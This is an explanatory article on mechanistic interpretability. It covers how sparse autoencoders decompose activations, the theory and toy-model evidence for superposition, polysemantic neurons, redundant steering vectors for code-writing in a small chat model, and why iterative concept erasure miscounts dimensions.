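# Why neural network features may not match human concepts: superposition, redundant encoding and disagreement between sparse autoencoders

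## Features, directions and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour through the numbers inside it. Much of the work is finding the parts in which a network stores information and working out what each part stands for. A standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to split the first network's internal numbers into simpler pieces. Many of these pieces respond to things people recognise, such as Arabic script or strings of DNA letters. Researchers disagree about whether the network uses these same pieces, and about how well people could understand the ones it does use.

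### Neurons, directions and three words to keep apart

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use for many interpretability experiments, the vector that passes from layer to layer has 768 numbers, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a mix of the 768 numbers in fixed proportions.

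In some parts of a network, each number is the output of one neuron, but interpreting neurons one at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that the network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it uses the same neuron for several things. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions, which may involve many neurons. There is even less reason to interpret individual numbers in the residual stream, the vector that passes between layers, because no operation there singles out one axis over another (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

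A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not anyone could name it. A *latent* is one unit of an SAE. A *human concept* is a category that people can understand and apply, such as "Wednesday" or "legal text". A latent that becomes active on court documents may correspond to a feature, part of one or a blend of several. The label "legal text" may describe that latent well in general, or only on the examples someone checked.

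Terminology varies between papers. Bricken and colleagues call the units of their SAE "features". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call such units "latents" in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, to avoid assuming that they are features. Barez and colleagues use "concept" for any distinct, reusable unit of information, whether or not it has a natural description in human terms.

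### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of the methods below rest on one assumption about how features sit in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has its own direction, and that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of those directions:

x ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ aᵢ

Here x is the activation vector, aᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. For a token from a French contract, x might be 3 times a "French" direction plus 2 times a "legal text" direction, plus a few smaller terms, with zᵢ equal to zero for nearly all other features.

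If this picture is right, projecting x onto aᵢ approximately measures how strongly feature i is present, and adding a multiple of aᵢ to x should shift the model's behaviour towards whatever the feature represents.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear view, in which directions are the best description of every concept in the network, from a weak version, in which they suit only some concepts. The weak version has a good deal of support. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activation vectors, and adding single directions changes behaviour in the intended way. Algorithms that depend on nonlinear transformations, and features spread over several interacting subspaces, count against the strong version. But a failure to find a direction is not always a counterexample. Bricken and colleagues recall a case in which one group found features that seemed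 not to be directions. When a second researcher reinterpreted the features, the linear view held, because the first group had looked for the wrong ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Only x is known in the equation above. Inferring both the directions and the weights from the data is called dictionary learning. If there are more directions than dimensions, say 4,096 directions in a 512-dimensional space, a given vector generally has infinitely many decompositions. The problem becomes tractable if we require sparsity, meaning that only a few weights are nonzero for any one input.

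Even with known directions, finding the sparsest weights exactly is NP-hard, which means that nobody has an efficient method for the general case. An SAE replaces the search with a single quick guess:

z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder, which multiplies the activation vector by a matrix W, adds a bias b and applies σ, a function that sets most of the results to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the vector from the nonzero latents. Each column dᵢ of the matrix D is the decoder direction of one latent, so the second line is again a weighted sum, x̂ = c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ, with learned directions dᵢ in place of the unknown aᵢ. Together, the decoder directions form the SAE's dictionary.

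The encoder's crudeness may be an advantage. Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger method might find structure that the network cannot access, since the network does not solve NP-hard problems between layers. An SAE encoder has roughly the same form as a network layer, so it should be about as good at extracting features.

Training adjusts W, D and the biases to make a loss small over millions or billions of activation vectors. In the original design the loss has two terms:

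L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and λ sets the importance of sparsity relative to accuracy. Researchers want to limit the *number* of active latents, but they use the L1 penalty instead because gradient descent cannot work on a count, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. In this design σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

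The L1 penalty, which stands in for a count of active latents, has two side effects. First, an SAE could lower the penalty without changing its reconstruction by halving every latent's activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction, so researchers hold the directions at unit length. Second, the penalty makes the SAE underestimate activations, which is harder to remove. Suppose a single latent has exactly the right direction and its true strength is s. If its activation is z, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2. This is below the true value however long training runs. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this systematic underestimation shrinkage.

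Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid the sparsity penalty. Their TopK design keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction term and the researcher chooses the sparsity directly. Later experiments also use two related designs. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

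Neither loss depends on whether a latent matches a human concept. Training rewards an SAE only for reconstructing vectors from few parts, so any such match is an empirical finding about the trained SAE.

### Measuring one dictionary and comparing two

Two numbers usually describe how well an SAE does its job. L0 is the number of latents active on an input, averaged over many inputs. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error of a trivial guess, namely the average activation vector x̄ every time:

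EV = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where E denotes an average over inputs. A perfect reconstruction has an explained variance of 1, and one no better than the trivial guess has 0. The two measures pull against each other. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained several kinds of SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. Their TopK version reached 0.862 with 32 active latents and 0.892 with 64. An SAE with the L1 penalty managed only 0.833 at an L0 of 62.

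Good scores on reconstruction and sparsity do not show that an SAE's latents are features. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active latent per input could place a latent at every point of the activation space and reconstruct perfectly without finding any structure.

A more demanding check is to put the reconstruction back into the network and measure how much worse its predictions get. The main SAE of Bricken and colleagues preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the original layer provides. OpenAI's largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on GPT-4 by a similar measure, yet Gao and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 running on the reconstruction predicts text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing budget. Such percentages depend heavily on the baseline, and this one is high because the comparison is with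 wiping the layer's output entirely, which severely damages the model's predictions.

Comparing two dictionaries raises a different difficulty, because latents have no natural order. Latent 17 of one SAE may be latent 9,000 of another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that one can shuffle the latents of an SAE without changing anything it computes. So the comparison has to pair latents by likeness, and the usual measure is the cosine similarity between decoder directions:

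cos(d, e) = d·e / (‖d‖ ‖e‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. A common rule counts two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. This threshold is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions almost always have a cosine within 0.1 of zero. But it is still fairly loose, because it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, where about half of one vector's squared length comes from the part perpendicular to the other.

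Researchers pair latents between two SAEs in two ways. Best-match pairing gives each latent in the first SAE its nearest neighbour in the second, and several latents can share a neighbour. One-to-one pairing allows each latent only one partner, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest average similarity. If the first SAE has three near-copies of a "French" latent and the second has one, best-match pairing counts all three as found again, while one-to-one pairing counts one. Paulo and Belrose prefer one-to-one pairing, and they require the encoder and decoder vectors to give the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

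The choice of matching rule makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same fraction of shared latents with either rule. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched from best-match to one-to-one pairing, the two sets of matched latents had an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical. The threshold matters much more. Raising it lowers the share of latents that reappear in every type of SAE they tested, although the ranking of the types stays the same. Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 for their GPT-2 dictionaries but 0.4 for a set that Google trained on its Gemma 2 model. A claim such as "30% of latents are shared" is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold.

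Such cosines are also meaningful only if both SAEs describe the same activation space. To compare latents from two separately trained networks, Bricken and colleagues looked at whether the latents become active on the same tokens.

### How latents get their labels

A trained SAE has thousands or millions of latents, each identified only by a number. To label one, a researcher collects the passages on which it is most active and looks for what they have in common. A large dictionary has too many latents to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the descriptions, and a second step scores them.

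Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude write an explanation of a latent from examples of its activity. Claude then used only that explanation to predict how active the latent would be on new tokens. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity over 540 tokens. Paulo and Belrose use a simpler variant, detection scoring, which tests whether an explanation can be used to tell 100 passages that activate the latent from 100 that do not. Their average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

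The choice of passages affects the result. One latent in the Anthropic study responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic script accounts for 98% of the tokens that activate the latent strongly, but only 25% of those that barely activate it. A label based only on the strongest examples would hide that difference, so Bricken and colleagues sampled from the whole range of activity. A scoring method can also give vague labels scores that are too high, which matters when a readable label is the evidence that a latent stands for a human concept.

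### What the 2023 work hoped to find

Bricken and colleagues used a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that still posed the problem. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. They chose such a small model partly because they expected it to have fewer "true features", so even a modest dictionary might cover them all.

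This rested on their tentative conjecture that the method would return some idealized set of features if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large. A smaller dictionary would then give a coarser summary of the same set, so picking exactly the right size would not matter much. They took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They also allowed that some features might be extended surfaces, in which case the question of how many features there are might not be well posed.

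The hope contains three separate questions, and evidence on one of them often passes for evidence on another.

- **Is there one correct set of units?** Leask and colleagues call such a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that it has no rival versions, leaves nothing out and contains nothing that splits into smaller parts. A network might have no such set.
- **Do SAEs find it?** If a correct set exists, training should recover it whatever the random starting point, up to the order, sign and scale of the units. Two runs that disagree cannot both have found it. Two runs that agree might still share a bias that comes from the method.
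- **Could people understand it?** A set of units could be real, and come out the same in every run, while some of its members correspond to nothing in human thought. The reverse is possible too: people may find every latent in a dictionary readable although the network does not divide its information that way.

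## How superposition packs many features into few dimensions

SAE dictionaries are usually larger than the layers they describe, because researchers expect a layer to hold more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, so a network that stores more features than that must use overlapping directions for some of them. Overlap causes errors, and the theory of superposition is mostly about when those errors harm the network's performance less than leaving features out would.

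The idea grew out of work on word vectors, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) credits to Arora and colleagues and to Goh. Arora's group showed that, under a simple statistical model of text, the vector for a word with several senses is roughly a sum of one vector per sense, weighted by how common each sense is. In an older, weaker sense, "superposition" means only that a network's vector for a combination is the sum of its vectors for the parts. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vision model whose vector for an image of an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its vectors for separate images of each. This weaker sense does not require more features than dimensions. The rest of this section uses the stronger sense, which does.

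### The 2022 toy model

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore built a small network for which they chose the features themselves. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

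h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here h plays the part of the activation vector, and column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ projects it onto each feature's direction in turn. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which is how much feature j leaks into the reading of feature i. This leakage is called interference. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

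L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

Elhage and colleagues trained the network with five features and two dimensions, and made the features increasingly rare. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

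A version without the ReLU never did this, however rare the features were. Its loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first term falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises with any overlap, positive or negative. In a linear network, the second term always cancels the gain from an extra feature. The ReLU changes this balance because it replaces negative readings with zero. If only one feature is active, negative leakage into the others adds no error, and a negative bias can also remove small positive leakage.

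When a model has two features and only one dimension, it can drop the second feature, give it the dimension to itself, or store it in the opposite direction to the first. A small change in the features' rarity or importance can abruptly switch which of these is best.

These results have held up in toy models. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced many of them for the original publication, although Redwood found that the boundaries between strategies look quite different with other activation functions. How many features a model stores depends on training settings and model width as well as on the data. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights a little at every step. With the same 1,000 features, a model trained with strong decay stored roughly as many features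 as it had dimensions, while one trained with weak decay stored nearly all of them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that narrow models drop some features even when all features are statistically alike, whereas wide models give every feature a direction.

### Five features on a pentagon

In the pentagon, five features, A to E, have directions of length 1 at angles of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. Neighbours are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.309. All other pairs are 144° apart and have a cosine of −0.809.

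If only A is active, at strength 1, projecting the stored vector onto the five directions gives 1 for A, 0.309 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.809 for C and D. A bias of −0.309 brings B and E down to zero, and the ReLU removes the negative values, leaving only A in the output. The same works for the other four features, so two numbers can represent any one of five features when only one is active at a time.

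If A and C are both active at strength 1, they largely cancel because their directions are 144° apart. Their sum is a vector of length 0.618 that points at 72°, which is the direction of B.

| Feature | Projection, A active | Output, A active | Projection, A and C active | Output, A and C active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0°) | 1 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| B (72°) | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| C (144°) | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
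| D (216°) | −0.809 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| E (288°) | 0.309 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The output omits both features that were present and contains one that was absent. Half of the ten possible pairs fail this way. The other half are neighbours, and the output recovers them exactly. When A and B are active, for example, each projects to 1.309, and the bias reduces both to 1.

Even in the successful case, the bias lowers the reading of A from 1 to 0.691, and a lone feature with a strength below 0.309 disappears. Making every direction about 20% longer, and scaling the bias to match, restores the reading of a full-strength feature to 1, but the weak features still disappear. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained also combined longer directions with a slight negative bias.

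### Why rarity makes the errors cheap

The A-and-C error matters less when features are rarely active together. Suppose each of the five features is active with probability p, independently of the others. If p is 0.5, 81% of inputs have two or more active features, and the pentagon is a poor code. If p is 0.01, about 4.8% of inputs have exactly one active feature and only 0.1% have more. The code then identifies the right feature on about 49 inputs for every one on which it might fail.

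*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, calculates the exact expected error of sharing a dimension and of dropping a feature in a simpler case. Two features, each independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so the stored number is h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). This is exact unless both features are active, when h is zero and the decoder outputs zero for both. Both are active with probability p², so the total expected error is 2p². Keeping only f₁ and decoding f₂ as zero gives an expected error of p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and when p is 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller.

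A linear decoder cannot exploit this rarity. The best one explains only half of each feature's variance, for any value of p. Researchers use simple classifiers called linear probes to detect concepts. In this example, a linear probe would therefore score poorly on a feature that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly, so a low score does not show that the network lacks the feature.

Many features of language occur far less often than one time in a hundred. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. Two unrelated features that each occur once in a million tokens would coincide about once in a trillion.

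The protection depends on inputs being ordinary. An attacker can look for an input that slightly activates many overlapping features at once, so that their leakage adds up in one place. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

### How many directions fit

In a high-dimensional space, two random directions are usually nearly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√m in size, where m is the number of dimensions. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, that is 0.036. Two-dimensional examples are misleading here because a plane has room for only a few widely separated directions.

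A short calculation gives the number that fit. The probability that two random directions have a cosine beyond ±ε is at most 2·exp(−mε²/2). With N directions there are about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of bad pairs stays below one as long as N is no larger than

N = exp(mε²/4)

This number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is the basis of the common claim that a network has room for exponentially many features. But it also depends on the square of the tolerance ε. In 768 dimensions, the formula guarantees more than 30 million directions at a tolerance of 0.3 but only six at 0.1, far fewer than the 768 exactly perpendicular directions available. The formula is a lower bound, and better arrangements exist, but the Welch bound, a standard result in geometry, limits how close to perpendicular the directions can be in any arrangement. It implies that when directions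 greatly outnumber dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine with an absolute value of about 1/√m or more.

Using the directions is also harder than fitting them in, because the leakage from all the active features adds up. If 32 features are active at strength 1, and their overlaps are random with a typical size of 0.036, the leakage into any one reading is typically about √32 × 0.036, or 0.2. A threshold can still separate that from a feature at full strength, but it could not with several hundred active features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a network can represent exponentially many features and read them out linearly when only a few are active at a time. Working out the directions from the activations is harder and requires further conditions.

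Computing with packed features requires even more width. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit about networks that must compute new yes-or-no features, each indicating whether two input features are both present. Storing these new features takes a width that grows only with the logarithm of their number, but a network of fixed depth and precision that can be set to compute any chosen list of them needs a width that grows at least with the square root of that number. The exponential count is therefore an upper limit on how many features a network can store, and a poor estimate of how many it computes.

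### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties. If the pentagon's horizontal and vertical axes are two neurons, superposition makes both of them polysemantic. The horizontal neuron's output is positive for A, B and E. The vertical neuron's is positive for B and C, and negative for D and E. With five features and only two neurons, the features cannot each have their own.

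The toy networks also suggest why the mixtures look so arbitrary. When features seldom occur together, training tends to place them in opposite directions along a shared dimension, because they rarely interfere with each other. If language models do something similar, some of their neurons should combine topics from quite different kinds of text, like the one that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests.

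Elhage and colleagues saw polysemantic neurons form in a network trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When the features were common, each neuron responded to only one. As the features became rarer, more neurons responded to several, until all of them did. At intermediate levels of rarity, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for a few others. Such a neuron seems to respond to a single feature if one checks only its strongest responses.

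But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Under Shi and colleagues' definition, which does not refer to neurons, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover all of them to a stated accuracy. Suppose that two features lie along two neurons, one each, and that we rotate both directions together by 45°. Each neuron is now polysemantic because it responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere and are not in superposition.

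Besides the rotation example, rival explanations include a nonlinear code. A neuron could store the digits 3 and 7 as the number 37. It would respond to both digits, but neither would have a direction, and recovering them would take several nonlinear steps. Elhage and colleagues think networks seldom use such codes because the codes are inefficient, though there are signs that directions don't carry all the meaning. If they did, multiplying a layer's whole output by a constant would make every feature stronger or weaker without changing which ones are present. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reports that in InceptionV1, an image classifier, such scaling changed what later layers represented.

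A neuron can also end up with two features by accident, not because the network lacks room. Training starts from random weights, and two features may begin with their strongest connection to the same neuron. If 100 features each landed on one of 100 neurons at random, about 26 neurons would get two or more. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises work by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed mathematically that such collisions can last through training even when there are more neurons than features. Penalties that favour sparse activity, or noise in the neurons, can hold these collisions in place.

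Some apparent polysemanticity comes from how researchers count concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that respond to words with several meanings, such as "bank". A standard measure counts a neuron that is active for both river banks and financial banks as two concepts sharing a neuron. Most of these neurons responded to the word form regardless of its meaning, which is a single property, and only a small remainder looked like real superposition.

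Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained language model. This matters for choosing a tool because a rotation is enough to recover features that are merely rotated away from the neurons, but no rotation can separate all the features if there are more of them than dimensions. In that case, something like an SAE becomes necessary.

### Evidence from real language models

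Elhage and colleagues thought superposition would probably generalise to real networks, but they were much less sure that the pentagons and other shapes would. Their own evidence was indirect. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer, which is what the toy model predicts.

The most quantitative later evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who studied the last step of a language model, which compares the final activation vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. They treated tokens as features and examined four families of open models, in which more than fifty thousand tokens share at most a few thousand dimensions. The squared overlaps between token vectors shrank roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, as in their toy model. The toy model also predicts that the part of the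 loss due to overlap falls as 1/m. In the real models, they fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

This is good evidence that language models work well with heavily overlapping vectors, but weaker evidence about the hidden layers, which the study did not measure. A language model is designed to have a vector for every token, so it has more vectors than dimensions at the output. Nobody imposes a similar list of features on the hidden layers. Shi and colleagues add that a matching exponent does not establish that overlap causes the loss to fall.

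For hidden layers, researchers mostly rely on SAEs. *Representational Capacity* (2026) presents SAE results as direct evidence for superposition because SAEs find far more interpretable directions than the space has dimensions. Those directions must overlap, but the researcher decides how many latents an SAE has. If several latents can describe one feature, a dictionary with more latents than dimensions does not show that the network has more features than dimensions. Barez and colleagues conclude that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". The hypothesis is plausible because these models evidently know about many rare things, but the direct demonstrations come from networks whose features the researchers chose in advance.

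### Hard to find is different from hard to understand

Superposition is often the first explanation people give when they can't make sense of a network's internals. It explains why individual neurons are unreadable, but we can't infer from it whether the features themselves are readable.

In the toy model the features are the inputs, and packing them together does not change what they mean. The five corners of the pentagon could stand for "Wednesday", "legal text" and three other familiar categories. Both neurons would then look like nonsense, even though every feature was a human concept. A network could also give each feature its own neuron, and some of those features could still be concepts no person has thought of. Elhage and colleagues declined to define features as things people understand. They gave the example of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, which might learn an important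 chemical structure that nobody recognises at first.

An unfamiliar feature can look like superposition. For example, a neuron that tracks entropy would respond when a gas gets hotter and also when two different gases mix at constant temperature. Someone who has never studied thermodynamics might well think these triggers are unrelated and call the neuron polysemantic, even though it represents a single quantity.

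A shortage of dimensions does change the features in one way. Elhage and colleagues gave some toy networks pairs of features, a and b, that were always present together but varied independently in strength. When the features were very rare, the network kept both and placed them side by side. As they became more common, it merged each pair into the single direction (a + b)/√2 and discarded (a − b)/√2, the part that distinguishes them. If an image model merged "fur" and "whiskers" in this way, it would have one feature for two human concepts. No method of analysing that layer could separate them, because the layer would no longer contain the difference.

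## One concept, many directions

If the linear representation hypothesis is right, a single direction should be enough both to detect a concept and to change the model's behaviour. But researchers have found hundreds of directions that all produce the same behaviour. They have also had to remove dozens of directions before a simple classifier stopped detecting a concept. Most of these results can occur without the network storing many copies of a concept, though such copies are one possible explanation.

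### Hundreds of vectors that produce code

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behavior. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) looked for different steering vectors with the same effect in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model whose activation vectors have 2,048 dimensions. The search started from a vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python when added at layer 8. An earlier method, which did not specifically target code, had found this vector by looking for additions at layer 8 that greatly change the activations at layer 16.

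Jacob G-W added the original vector on a single prompt and recorded the average layer-16 activation vector across the tokens, then used gradient descent to adjust a new vector at layer 8 to reproduce that average. After every step, the procedure removed any part of the new vector that lay along an earlier one, which kept all the vectors at right angles to each other. It produced 1,558 vectors before new ones began shrinking to zero.

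Jacob G-W judged the vectors mainly by reading the model's output. Most vectors up to the 800s made the model write code, usually in Python, although number 893 gave something like JavaScript. Most vectors after about number 1,032 did not produce code. Jacob G-W also compared the model's next-token probabilities under each new vector with those under the original. The gap was close to zero up to about vector 700 and erratic after that. The new vectors had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original, and those that Jacob G-W shortened to 7 stopped working.

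### Could all the vectors share one weak component?

Suppose that only one direction d matters, and that a vector's effect depends on how far it pushes along d. Vectors at right angles to each other can all contain a little of d. Bessel's inequality, a standard result in linear algebra, limits how much. For perpendicular vectors u₁ to uₙ of length 1, and d also of length 1,

Σᵢ (uᵢ·d)² ≤ 1

Each term is a squared cosine, so if all n vectors have the same cosine with d, that cosine is at most 1/√n. The axes of an n-dimensional space reach this limit with its diagonal. For 800 vectors, the limit is 0.035. Only 11 of the vectors could have a cosine of about 0.3 with the true direction, though one early reply to the post suggested that all of them might.

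Extra length can make up for a small cosine. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 pushes 0.7 units along d, as far as the original vector, with length 7, would push with a cosine of 0.1. So one direction could in principle account for all 800 vectors, and that would also explain why the later ones had to be longer.

However, a cosine of 0.035 with d is hardly more than chance. In 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.022, and about 5% of random directions have a cosine with d above 0.035. If such a small component along d were enough to make the model write code, about one in twenty random vectors of length 20 should do the same. This would be easy to test, and a much lower rate would rule out the simplest version of the explanation.

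### What averaging can show

Averaging provides another test. Suppose that n perpendicular vectors all have length 20 and the same component along d. Their average has that component too, but its length is only 20/√n because their other components largely cancel. If only the component along d mattered, the average should work as well as any single vector while adding less in unrelated directions.

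With the average of the first 20 vectors, the model still gave its usual answer, and with the average of the first two, it produced code only some of the time. This is evidence against a single direction with a simple linear effect.

A reply pointed out that the average of 20 vectors has a length of only about 4.5, and even individual vectors fail at length 7. Multiplying the average by √n restores the original length, and the rescaled averages did produce code. This is weak evidence for a shared direction, because rescaling also makes the push along d √n times larger than in any single vector.

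The success of the rescaled average is stronger evidence against the opposite idea, that each vector works through a separate mechanism. The average contains each of the 20 vectors at a length of about 4.5, which is too short for any of them to work alone, so their effects must combine somewhere. But rescaled averages of vectors that make the model pose a maths or science problem worked only sometimes.

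One simple possible explanation for the code results is that a vector's effect grows with the square of its length. A vector cut from length 20 to 7 would then keep about 12% of its effect, and a plain average of 20 vectors would keep about 5%. The rescaled average would keep all of it if the vectors did not interact. If this explanation is right, subtracting the vectors should also work as well as adding them.

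Another reader of the post added the code vectors one at a time at layer 8, using a prompt about feeding a cat, and compared the activation vectors at layer 16. For most code vectors, the resulting activations had high cosine similarities with each other, much higher than for randomly initialised vectors. Some agreement was expected, because the search had trained the code vectors to produce the same activations at layer 16, though on a different prompt.

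So in a nonlinear network, vectors that are perpendicular at layer 8 can lead to nearly the same state eight layers later. This depends on how the layers in between transform their input, and it can happen even if the model doesn't have 800 "code" features at layer 8.

Jacob G-W considered redundant storage as an explanation. A common feature such as code has to combine with many others, so the model might keep several versions and use whichever interferes least. Two apparently rarer behaviours, talking like an alien species and posing maths or science problems, did have fewer closely matching vectors. But Jacob G-W noticed this only after seeing the results, and doubted that a model would need 800 versions of anything. The post suggests letting the model write code normally and checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its activations. If none are, the vectors trigger the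 behaviour artificially and the model does not use them itself.

### Directions that later layers ignore

There is an even easier way to get many steering vectors from one. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in the model's outputs for any small change in an activation vector. If J has a null space, meaning that there are directions v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v + v₀ has the same effect as v to a first approximation. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that their effect on the outputs does not determine them, even up to scale.

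They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, including sentiment and truthfulness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector v from 50 pairs of prompts by averaging the difference in activations between the prompt with more of the trait and the one with less. They then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to v and used classifiers to score the text the model produced with each version. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, which divides the difference in averages by the typical spread and counts as negligible below 0.2. Over ten random additions, Cohen's d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. A larger test with 50 additions gave higher values for sentiment, 0.265 and 0.291.

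These results fit the theory, but they do not show that a trait has several directions. The altered vector v + v₀ still contains all of v. Even if v and v₀ both have length 1, v + v₀ is only 45° from v, and if v is much longer, adding v₀ barely changes its direction. A model with only one direction for sentiment would pass the same test as long as most other directions had little influence on sentiment. In a 2,048-dimensional space, a vector can still vary in 2,047 dimensions when its component along one direction is fixed.

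A second experiment by Venkatesh and Kurapath compared vectors that point in different directions. One was again the average difference, and the other was the first principal component, the direction along which activations on the same prompts varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine of −0.54, but Cohen's d between their effects was only 0.19. This means either that the vectors produce similar effects in different ways or that neither has much effect. Such a result is therefore most informative for traits that v clearly changes on its own.

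### Removing a concept one direction at a time

Probes raise the same question about reading a concept. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier to detect a concept and removes the classifier's direction θ from every activation vector. It then trains a new classifier on what remains. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) gives the update as

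Pᵢ₊₁ = Pᵢ(I − θᵢθᵢᵀ / θᵢᵀθᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the combined effect of the removals so far. After k rounds, the activations have lost k dimensions. The procedure stops when a new classifier does no better than guessing.

A concept can remain in a network's representations after many directions are removed. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the INLP paper describes demographic attributes as occupying "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions. Researchers sometimes treat such a count as the number of dimensions a network uses for the concept. Jin and colleagues use an example with only two dimensions to prove that this is a mistake.

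To make the example concrete, let S be the sentiment of a review and N its formality, and suppose that the two are independent and vary equally. One neuron outputs S + N and another outputs N, so

x = (S + N, N)

A classifier for positive and negative reviews has to cancel out formality, so it subtracts the second neuron from the first, which gives it the direction (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves only the sum of the two neurons, S + 2N, where S is sentiment and N is formality. A second classifier can still use this sum to get the sign of S right about 65% of the time, so INLP has to remove another direction. INLP therefore counts two directions for sentiment, although sentiment is a single number that was written into the activations once.

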